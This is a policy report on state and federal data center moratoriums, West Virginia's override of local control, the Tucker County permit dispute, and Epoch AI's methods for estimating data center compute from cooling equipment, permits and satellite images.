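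At New Carlisle's ratio of compute to power, 50 MW supports at most about 40,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of what that campus holds. The threshold therefore covers any frontier-size site and many far smaller ones. But the order doesn't affect local permits, so a developer can still get land rezoned and a site plan approved during the pause.

Lawyers disagree about how long the pause can last. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, say up to one year. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), one year is only Hochul's description, and the order has no fixed deadline but ends the pause when the Department of Public Service completes a statewide environmental review. If Foley & Lardner is right, a slower review means a longer pause, so developers would benefit from a quick, narrow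 study and opponents from a broad one.

*How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) quotes Hochul's promise of rules to protect ratepayers, the environment, the grid and communities, a stated purpose that has little to do with AI as such. The grid was the most urgent of these concerns. By May 2026 developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers in New York, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. Developers won't build all of the nearly 12 GW, but that total is more than ten times the load of New Carlisle's computing equipment.

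Four months into the pause, the state had still not settled what its review would cover. The Public Service Commission issued a draft list of subjects in September. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reports that the list includes water, farmland, wildlife, noise, public health and the effect on other customers' bills. The commission allowed 30 days for comments. In October, 56 legislators asked for 120 days and five public hearings, and warned that the review cannot cover anything the final list omits (New York State Senate, *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment*, 2026).

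In November, 24 groups objected that the draft was mostly about how data centers connect to the grid, according to Earthjustice's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). They wanted a study of all the effects data centers have on their surroundings, not only those of new connection rules. Later that month, Earthjustice asked for a second technical conference because speakers at the first had assumed fossil fuels would power the sites until 2035 or later (*Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul*, 2026).

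The draft's published list of subjects doesn't include how many chips a site will hold or who will use them. The commission can still revise the list, and adding those questions would take little extra work. Without them, New York could complete the country's first statewide study of large data centers without learning more about their compute than St. Joseph County knew.

The legislature wants a stricter law. On June 4 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would put a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). DLA Piper notes that before a project's public hearing, residents would get a notice of its projected energy use, water use and tax incentives. This smaller provision is the most useful one for anyone tracking compute. Residents of Beaver Dam, Wisconsin,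 learned their data center's power demand only after a judge stepped in.

The Act may never take effect. Hodgson Russ predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* that Hochul would probably veto it by the end of the year, since the order already deals with many of the same concerns. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that on December 2 the bill was still on its way to the governor.

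Maine nearly paused data center construction before New York did. Its legislature voted earlier in 2026 to bar permits for data centers until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt one project that had strong community support (Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026)). Mills said she would otherwise have signed it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. New York's exception for completed applications protects advanced projects without naming any. A similar clause might have saved Maine's bill if that project's application was far enough along.

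### West Virginia's override

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in April 2025, covers "high impact" data centers, which have at least 90 MW of IT power and start service on or after July 1, 2025. Counties and cities can no longer subject these sites to local zoning, noise and lighting rules, building permits, inspections or licenses (State of West Virginia, *High Impact Data Center Program*, 2025). The law also diverts most of the sites' property tax away from local bodies (Tony, *Input on data centers sought*, 2025). Counties therefore lose both control over these projects and much of their financial reason to want them.

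Other states have limited local power less drastically. According to The Regulatory Review, some require municipalities to process applications faster or restrict the grounds for refusing them.

The West Virginia Legislature justified the law partly on national security grounds. It found in *Data Centers* that China is positioning itself to lead the world in data centers, that the United States should maximize its computing power at home, and that the concentration of data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, invites cyberattacks and espionage.

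The argument about China supports building more data centers in the United States, but it is a much weaker reason to override a county's objections to a particular one, because the same chips could usually go to another American site. The case for overriding counties would be stronger if local refusals added up to a national shortage, but Miklian's estimates of their effect on construction are too uncertain to show that.

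The argument about Loudoun County is even weaker. Hackers reach a data center through its networks, so moving it a few hours' drive west doesn't protect it from them. Spreading sites out offers more protection against regional blackouts and physical attacks, but the findings mention neither threat. The section of the law that contains the findings also sets no security requirements for data centers.

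Under West Virginia's law, a company must notify the state when it knows that a site meets the definition, and the notice must include the site's known or expected power consumption. The state has 14 days to certify the site. Anything the company marks as confidential business information is then exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Act. The exemption does not depend on whether the information has value as a trade secret, so opponents cannot challenge it on that ground, as Meta's opponents could in Wisconsin.

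The commerce secretary must, however, keep a complete list of certified sites. The governor and legislature can get the list, minus the identifying details that companies want kept confidential. No other state approval process described so far comes as close to producing a register of large data centers. The list is almost useless to residents, but it could be valuable for national tracking if the federal government had access to it.

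| Information about a new site | New York during the pause | West Virginia, 90 MW or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning records and hearings | Continue | None |
| Local building permits | Continue | None |
| State air permit | On hold, unless the application was already complete | Available, but companies can redact trade secrets |
| Expected power use | Grid and utility filings | Grid filings if the site uses the grid, plus a notice that can be confidential |

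### The redacted permit in Tucker County

State permit records gave residents of Tucker County, in West Virginia's mountains, little information about who would use a proposed power plant. In March 2025 a company called Fundamental Data applied for an air permit for the Ridgeline Facility, a gas-fired plant on a former coal mine near the towns of Thomas and Davis. The application did not mention a data center. In its *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet*, the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection warned of "potential misinformation" on this point and said the application did not settle who would use the power. Opponents say the company itself has described the project as one of the largest data center complexes in the world (Howes 2026, *Groups seek a hearing after procedural dismissals in Fundamental Data permit appeals*, a statement from the West Virginia Highlands Conservancy).

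Fundamental Data blacked out the plant's configuration and technical details of its turbines and pollution controls. It relied on an older rule about air pollution records, so the redactions would have been possible without House Bill 2014. Hundreds of people commented, many asking for the missing information. In April the department's lawyers told the company that the redactions might not qualify, because state rules don't let anyone withhold the types and amounts of pollution a plant emits. The company replied on May 7, and five days later the department accepted the redactions, reasoning that plant-wide totals for fuel, emissions and operating hours could substitute for the redacted details.

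Ridgeline's turbines can burn 5,650 million British thermal units of gas an hour, which is about 1,656 MW of heat. Gas plants turn roughly 35 to 60 percent of the heat from their fuel into electricity, depending on their design, so the plant could generate roughly 580 to 990 MW.

The pollution limits lower the plant's average output. At full output on gas, the turbines would emit 30.8 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour, and the permit limits the plant's emissions to less than 100 tons a year. That allows about 6,500 hours at full output, or three quarters of the year, before counting the extra pollution from starting up. Average output could therefore be at most about 430 to 740 MW. If all of that power went to computing equipment as efficient as New Carlisle's, it would support 340,000 to 580,000 H100-equivalents.

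So the redactions hardly matter for estimating how much compute the site might hold, but they matter much more to the neighbors. The hourly emissions figures come from the turbine manufacturer's data, and outsiders can't check whether those figures are realistic without knowing the make and number of turbines.

After a two-day hearing in December 2025, the state's Air Quality Board rejected all but one of the opponents' objections. However, it wrote that the plant's potential pollution "greatly exceeds the limits contained in the permit" and required extra testing once the plant is running (Schulz, in *Regulators Reaffirm Approval For Microgrid Generator, Data Center In Tucker County*).

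Opponents then went to court. *Community, Conservation Groups Ask Courts To Properly Review Challenges* (Schulz, 2026) reports that an appeals court dismissed both of their cases on procedural grounds in August 2026, holding that one belonged in the state's Supreme Court and that the final permit had made the other moot. Seventeen months after the application, no court had ruled on whether the redactions were lawful. Howes also quotes a complaint about Roger Hanshaw, the Speaker of the House of Delegates, who represents the developer in the case while the legislature may soon consider changes to House Bill 2014.

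Legislators have already had chances to change West Virginia's override. In February 2026 the House voted down two amendments, on local control and water protection, before approving rules for certifying data centers (Coyne, *WV House passes new data center development rules without local control*, 2026). A separate bill to restore local control went to committee that month and got no further, according to BillTrack50's *WV HB5620* (2026).

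### What the federal government leaves to localities

No federal rule overrides counties the way West Virginia's law does. President Trump's July 2025 order speeds up only federal permits, so a council can still refuse to rezone land for a project that has every federal permit it needs. The order also can't shorten a local court fight like the one over Prince William Digital Gateway.

Later federal policy is less clear. The administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and a December 2025 executive order exempts state data center laws from that proposal. But the order also tells agencies to look for funding they could withhold from states with "onerous AI laws". According to The Regulatory Review, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that this part has no exemption for data center laws. A state that passes a moratorium therefore can't be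 sure of keeping its federal funding.

In August 2026, Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The short bill would forbid the head of any federal agency to override state or local authority over land use, zoning, siting or permits for data centers. It would also forbid agencies to make federal funds for a data center depend on a state or locality giving up that authority.

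The bill would protect less than its title suggests. It would not apply on federal land, and Congress could still override local rules by passing another law. The funding clause covers money for data centers, so an agency might still withhold other funding from a state. The bill would not help Tucker County, because it limits federal agencies and the state legislature took away the county's powers.

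### The bill for a national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal pause on data center construction. Their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would cover AI data centers with a peak load above 20 MW that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and facilities that develop or run AI models at scale. Brookings reports that the pause would last until Congress enacts a broad AI law that secures "the safety and prosperity of the American people". Sanders's reasons for a moratorium include lost jobs, concentrated power and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

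People worried about existential risk disagree about the bill. Supporters point out that larger models take more compute to train and run. If companies can't build data centers, the largest models should arrive later, leaving more time for safety research and legislation. A construction ban is also simple to explain and fairly easy to check, because a large campus is hard to hide, and the same would be true of an international agreement that limited construction. The public is already angry about data centers, so a bill about them may get legislators to discuss a pause on AI even if it never passes.

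#### Existing chips would stay in use

Under a ban on new construction, companies could still use the chips they have and improve the software around a model, such as its tools and the programs that check its answers. For example, if a model solves a problem half the time and a reliable program can tell right answers from wrong ones, making two independent attempts raises the success rate to 75 percent. But the second attempt doubles the compute used, so a shortage of chips would limit this kind of progress too.

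Owners could also put better chips in existing buildings. They normally replace chips every three to six years, or between a sixth and a third of the stock each year. Suppose that new chips do twice as much computing per watt as the ones they replace, and that without a ban total compute would double every year. Total compute would then still grow by 17 to 33 percent during a one-year ban, which would set it back by about seven to nine months. The delay would be shorter if sites under construction were exempt, and longer if companies were already replacing chips faster than they could build.

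Researchers find ways to get more from the same hardware, so less compute does not translate directly into less capable models. Some critics of the bill expect a one-year freeze to delay the most capable models by only a few months. That estimate seems reasonable for a short ban, but the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has no end date. After several years, existing sites would run out of room and power for much larger training runs, and the delay could be substantial.

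A related worry is that the end of a pause could bring a rush of construction and a sudden jump in capabilities, because companies would have spent the pause saving money, ordering chips and arranging power. This is a good argument against a short pause with a known end date, but a weaker one against a pause that ends with binding safety rules, since those rules would cover the new compute. However, the bill's condition for ending the pause is vague enough that a weak law might satisfy it.

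#### Projects could move to other countries

American restrictions don't bind developers in China or anywhere else, and a pause would give them time to catch up. American companies could also build abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists local opposition among the pressures to do so, along with slow grid connections, permits and equipment shortages. Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive rules and investment.

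Many people worried about advanced AI most want to slow training, which may also be the easiest kind of computing to move. Brookings explains that answering users' questions works better close to the users, while a training run can take place almost anywhere. A moratorium could therefore send the next frontier training site to Abu Dhabi while question answering stays in Virginia and Texas.

Moving data centers abroad would make compute governance harder. The host country might have no equivalent of the county records, utility filings and air permits from which the public learned so much about American campuses, and its government could have legal power to demand data from the site. Host countries would also gain leverage over the United States. The sites could be less safe as well. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East.

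It is hard to say how much capacity has moved abroad because of American restrictions. Brookings describes the pressure to build abroad but doesn't estimate how much has moved in response to local opposition. Gulf agreements announced in May 2025 came before almost all of the local restrictions that Miklian counted, so they are poor evidence that those restrictions pushed capacity abroad.

The American cases suggest that companies facing local opposition move only short distances, if at all. Tract and Microsoft announced other projects near the sites they gave up, Project Blue stayed where it was, and xAI moved only its turbines across a state line. But these are a handful of well-reported disputes, and they would not include a company that quietly chose Abu Dhabi over Ohio.

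Companies have a good reason to stay in the United States if they can. It still has some of the fastest times to get power to a new site, according to Brookings, and delay appears to be expensive, based on the Carnegie model. As long as only some counties refuse data centers, another American county will often be the quickest alternative. A national moratorium would remove that alternative, so evidence from county restrictions probably understates how much construction it would send abroad.

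Unlike counties, the federal government can control exports of advanced chips. A moratorium combined with strict export limits would lose much less compute to other countries than a moratorium alone. But the combination would be harder to pass, because it would hurt chipmakers and allied governments as well as AI companies.

Researchers could use New York's order to measure displacement by tracking how many of the developers behind the 12 GW of connection requests withdraw, and whether they then file for similar loads in Pennsylvania, Ohio or Quebec. They would need the developers' names, which shell companies often hide, and would have to account for developers that file in several places while planning to build in only one.

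#### Companies could build smaller sites

Any size threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Matching the 1,037 MW of computing equipment at New Carlisle would take 52 sites under a limit of 20 MW per site, or 21 under New York's limit of 50 MW. Splitting a campus this way costs more and makes it harder to train one model on all the chips, although the cluster that includes New Carlisle already spans three states.

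Many small sites could be harder to track than one large site. A request for 1,100 MW attracts attention from grid planners, reporters and neighbors, while a request for 19 MW could be mistaken for a factory's. Verification would also be harder, since inspectors would have dozens of buildings to visit.

Careful drafting can prevent the simplest way around a moratorium's size limit, which is to divide a campus into pieces. West Virginia counts a group of facilities on several parcels as one data center if they reach 90 MW together, so that a developer can qualify for the benefits. A moratorium could use the same wording. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill also covers facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, which might include a distributed cluster, depending on how regulators defined "at scale". Whether companies are already shrinking projects to avoid local limits is also unclear.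 Miklian's study included project size but did not look for proposals just below a threshold.

#### The issue could become partisan

Some people who want strong AI regulation fear that the bill will make such regulation harder to get. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are two of the best-known politicians on the American left. If voters come to see limits on AI as a left-wing environmental cause, Republicans may reject later proposals that have nothing to do with water or electricity.

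The local evidence doesn't support this fear. Most of the places in Miklian's ballot study had voted for Trump, and the restrictive side won in all of them. Barrett, whose bill would protect local control, is a Republican, as is Representative Nancy Mace, who has supported a moratorium in South Carolina.

The fear is better founded in Congress. Brookings found that the bill had gained little support, especially among Republicans and among Democrats who don't want to fall behind China. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, has since called for a national moratorium, but the one Mace supported was in her own state. Voters can oppose a data center in their county and still want the country to build more.

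The left is also divided. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium a "terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth. That is plausible, because a ban on new sites would make existing ones more valuable, and a few large companies own most of them.

A deeper problem for the alliance is that its members want different things. In the Reddit study by Koyama and colleagues, resource use, contested siting and secrecy made up 77 percent of the opposing arguments, leaving at most 23 percent for jobs, corporate power and the dangers of AI itself. This suggests a different picture from the one offered by some people worried about existential risk, who argue that neighbors' complaints about water and noise are part of a wider anger at AI and the companies behind it, and that people fight data centers because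 zoning is where they have power. The study may understate that anger, because posts about data centers naturally dwell on their physical effects.

If most opponents care mainly about local effects, developers can win many of them over without slowing AI. Companies have offered water-saving cooling and payments for power plants at Project Blue and Hyperion, and they could do the same nationally. People who oppose data centers in order to slow AI would then lose many of their allies while construction continued.

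## How Epoch AI estimates compute from permits and satellite images

A moratorium with a size threshold, like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, needs someone who can find and measure large data centers. Epoch AI, the research group that estimated New Carlisle's compute at 818,000 H100-equivalents, does this mostly without the owners' help. Its staff find sites through news and satellite images and look up permits and company statements. They then use a model of cooling equipment and a model of chips to estimate IT power and compute.

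Epoch AI's directory now covers 99 data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. It counts buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km. The cluster that links chips in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania therefore counts as several data centers.

### Finding a site

Epoch AI gets most of its leads from company announcements, news stories, social media and other databases. *The New York Times* first alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, according to its *Methodology*. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the area and found a large patch of newly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. While trying to locate part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers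 also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Three features in combination usually give it away:

- Cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form neat rows along the walls.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is normally an open slab with electrical equipment on it, while in China a building often covers it.

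Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, which is enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Recognizing the equipment requires pixels of 50 centimeters or less, and counting small fans requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also contributed to Epoch AI's database, doubts that images alone are a good way to find data centers from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic. The Mississippi search fits that view, since it began with a newspaper story and a county name. When a search of the images fails, Epoch AI looks for a text source with a more precise address, often a permit.

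### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which equipment outside the building has to remove. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media for its article *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The researchers first identify the type of cooling, then count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into a capacity for each unit. Two formulas do the rest:

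IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lights. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

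An image of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a flow of water instead, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute equal one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

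144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent, which is good evidence that the model can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from a photograph, but weaker evidence about how much computing the tower serves. At Google's usual overhead, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve at least 175 MW of computing equipment, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each of the site's three finished buildings at only 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers, or may run its towers well below the flow in the permit. Cooling capacity is therefore closer to an upper limit on IT power than a measurement of it.

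The method also fails when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they later found the mistake.

If a site is known to use evaporative cooling towers, the projected water use in its records gives a second, rough estimate of the heat it produces.

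### From power to chips

Once the researchers have an IT power figure, they divide it by the power that each chip needs, including its share of other equipment:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server the size of a rack that contains 72 B200 chips, the two multiply to about 1.74. The last step converts chips into a common unit:

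H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, the format most frontier training runs use. Inference more often uses a simpler 4-bit format, so the unit suits training better than inference.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, makes a good test because its IT power is public. In September 2026 an executive at Oracle, which owns the chips, said that the six buildings delivered so far represented 618 MW. That is 103 MW each, the same figure that the campus's builder, Crusoe, had reported earlier. The calculation for the first building assumes B200 chips, which Nvidia rates at about 1,200 watts and which do about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100:

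1,200 W × 1.74 = 2,088 W per chip

103 MW ÷ 2,088 W = about 49,300 chips

49,300 × 2.5 = about 123,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 127,000 for the same building, from roughly 50,000 chips.

The power figure also settles an ambiguity in how the industry counts chips. A GB200 is a module with two B200 chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Since 100,000 chips would need about 209 MW, twice what the building has, the phrase must mean 50,000 chips.

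For most sites, outsiders don't know which chips are inside, so Epoch AI's researchers infer them from what the owner was probably buying about three months before the building opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, they assume a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership estimates who bought what mainly from financial information, including Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. Local records help with this step mainly by identifying the owner.

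Identifying the chips' owner and user can change the estimate a great deal. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI listed Meta as the "speculative" owner and user of the chips at a campus that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, according to its *AI data centers updates*. In the same revision, Epoch AI changed the expected mix of chips, and the campus's projected compute fell from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents.

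The year a building opens affects the estimate even more. Each building in Omaha has 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in 2024, holds an estimated 40,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI expects a fifth, due to open in 2028, to hold about 400,000.

| Site | Chips (mostly inferred) | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Lincoln, Nebraska | Google TPU v6e and v7 | 141 MW | 198,000 | 1,400 |
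| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPU v5e to v7 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

A megawatt in Lincoln therefore supports about seven times as much compute as a megawatt in Zhangbei. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed the Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, but a month later its *Alibaba Zhangbei* put the site at 32,000, about a quarter of the earlier estimate. Most of the drop is probably due to the assumption that the site uses H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet American export rules.

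These ratios also improve the estimate for Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the utility requested 1,300 MW. Oracle and OpenAI are involved there too, so Abilene is a better guide than New Carlisle. If the 1,300 MW covers the whole facility, dividing by 1.4 gives about 930 MW of IT power, which would support roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents with Abilene's chips. The university list's figure of 902 MW for Port Washington may leave out cooling and other overhead, which would explain why it is so much lower than the utility's.

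Epoch AI also estimates hardware cost from IT power. Its current figure is $26 billion per gigawatt, down from the $30 billion used in the Louisiana tax estimates.

### Accuracy and coverage

Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, for example, the true value is probably between about 71 and 140 MW.

The evidence for this accuracy is encouraging but limited. The researchers have obtained the actual cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In other cases they compared the model's results with other estimates, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those estimates. They had also adjusted the model to fit the reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Product specifications suggest that real cooling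 capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

Estimates are more reliable when they draw on several independent sources. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. The ratio of that figure to the 103 MW of IT power is 1.43, close to the usual assumption of 1.4.

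Dates are harder to estimate than size. In July 2026 Abilene's fifth and sixth buildings had roofs, but the researchers could not confirm that the buildings were running. Oracle announced their delivery on September 10, and the directory added them on October 28. On November 1 it added the last two buildings without direct evidence that they had opened, assuming they would take about as long to finish as an earlier one. About a quarter of Abilene's listed compute depends on that assumption.

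Epoch AI's forecasts have a mixed record. In November 2025 it predicted that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and its current estimate is 1.475 million. It also expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total facility power in July 2026. Passing 1 GW takes seven buildings at 147 MW each, so the campus probably reached that level about four months late.

The database's coverage has grown much faster than its accuracy. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On December 3, the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the researchers also have to estimate the world total, which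 they do from chip sales.

Much of the missing compute is probably in small or old buildings. Sites under 100 MW get less press and are harder to spot, and the directory mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Coverage of frontier compute should be above 46 percent, because the researchers look for the largest sites first.

Compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' guide partly disagrees, and the evidence since then supports a middle position. Analysts can now make usable estimates of power from images where the cooling is visible, but they still can't identify the chips. The Zhangbei revision shows how much a compute estimate depends on guessing the chip correctly.

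### What images show and what local documents add

Satellite images are most useful for checking what has already been built, including whether companies' claims are true. Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from April 3, which showed unfinished foundations. What looked like steel framing did not near completion until August. Khazna originally promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

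Satellite images can also help analysts estimate grid power if they know the capacity of a similar substation. At Colossus in Memphis, the utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, and the utility also gave 150 MW as the figure for the additional supply.

Local documents are more useful for buildings that don't exist yet. In Omaha, images show three buildings and enough cleared land for two more. Epoch AI therefore expects a fourth and fifth building in 2028, but it has to guess their dates from how long the third took. An approved site plan could confirm that Google intends to build them. For Abilene, the researchers had blueprints from an air permit application, and a state filing listed December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for the second building's data halls.

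Air permits also list the number and capacity of backup generators. Owners have often bought enough generators to run a whole site through a blackout, which made their total capacity a reasonable guide to the site's peak power. But the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than peak power, so estimates based on generators alone would understate peak power at the sites that matter most.

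| Fact | Satellite images | Local documents |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Yes, if analysts know roughly where to look | Exact address |
| Construction progress | Yes | Planned dates, which can slip |
| Current IT power | Estimate, if cooling is visible | Hints from generators and grid requests |
| Later phases | Cleared land at most | Number of buildings, sometimes blueprints |
| Backup generators | Number, in sharp images | Number and capacity |
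| Owner | Sometimes a hint from the building's design | Usually, though it may be a shell company |
| Chips | No | Rarely |
| Tenant | No | Rarely |
| Workload | No | No |

A data center's tenant can change without leaving any trace outside the building, because a new tenant doesn't need new cooling towers or another air permit. xAI built Colossus to train Grok, but by June 2026 Epoch AI listed Anthropic as its user. Plans for unbuilt phases change hands too. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI planned to expand in Abilene to 2.1 GW but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the neighboring 900 MW site.

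For this reason, the group separately estimates how each company uses compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A company's own statements can be the best inputs. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. But no one can tell from a company total which building is training a new model this month.

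### Tracking Huawei's data center at Horinger

China offers a test of how well the method works without American-style permits. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the compute at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, which makes them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four buildings that appear complete, with cooling for about 286 MW of IT power.

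To tell whether the buildings were running, Epoch AI looked for small signs in the images. Water vapor hung over the cooling towers at one building. Some fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when the blades move while the satellite takes its picture. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

Companies reportedly occupy about 76 percent of the server racks in the surrounding development zone. To estimate how much of each building's capacity is in use, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity by that percentage, which gives 170 MW for the three buildings in operation.

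Using sales data and assuming four months between sale and installation, Cottier and Bye estimated that Huawei had filled the three buildings with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the high end is almost four times the low end. Even the high end is less than a tenth of the current estimate for Colossus 2. It is therefore much more certain that Horinger is far behind the largest American site than that the 81,000 estimate is accurate.

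Chinese officials and companies did publish some useful information. In September 2026 the local government announced that the "completion acceptance filing" for the fourth building was done, and Epoch AI used the notice to predict a December opening. According to another report, a building still under construction could hold 100,000 AI accelerator cards and would use Huawei's next generation of chips. None of the American approval records described so far gives a chip count or model. Local publicity in China can therefore reveal more about compute than an American permit, but officials and companies choose what to release, and residents have little means of making them disclose the rest.

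A visit can fill some gaps. Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) toured a campus called Galaxy in the same region and reported in *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* that its first phase was 120 MW. Epoch AI had recorded 118 MW a few days before they published. Tan and colleagues also found no local backlash of the kind now common in Texas. Without opponents, there are no lawsuits or contested hearings to bring out documents like those that have supplied much of what the public knows about data centers in the United States.

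Ownership is uncertain as well. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* says that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, possibly owns and uses the chips at another large site in Inner Mongolia. The Cedar Rapids entry is just as tentative about Meta, so American permits don't reliably identify the owner either.

### What would be lost if permits were sealed

Epoch AI's work on two Google sites in Nebraska, about an hour's drive apart, suggests that it can estimate a site's compute without permit records. For Omaha, it had a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. For Lincoln, *Google Lincoln* lists only images, the cooling model and information about chips as its sources, with no regulatory filings. It still estimates the site at 141 MW and 198,000 H100-equivalents and includes a projection through 2027. Sealing permits would not stop anyone from measuring a large site with ordinary cooling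 once it is running.

Sealing permits would, however, make those measurements harder to check. The Omaha permit provided one of the few independent tests of the cooling model. If states had sealed such documents, Epoch AI could still have published its 210.5 MW figure, but readers would have had less reason to believe it. Cooling designs also change as chips get hotter, so the model will need new tests.

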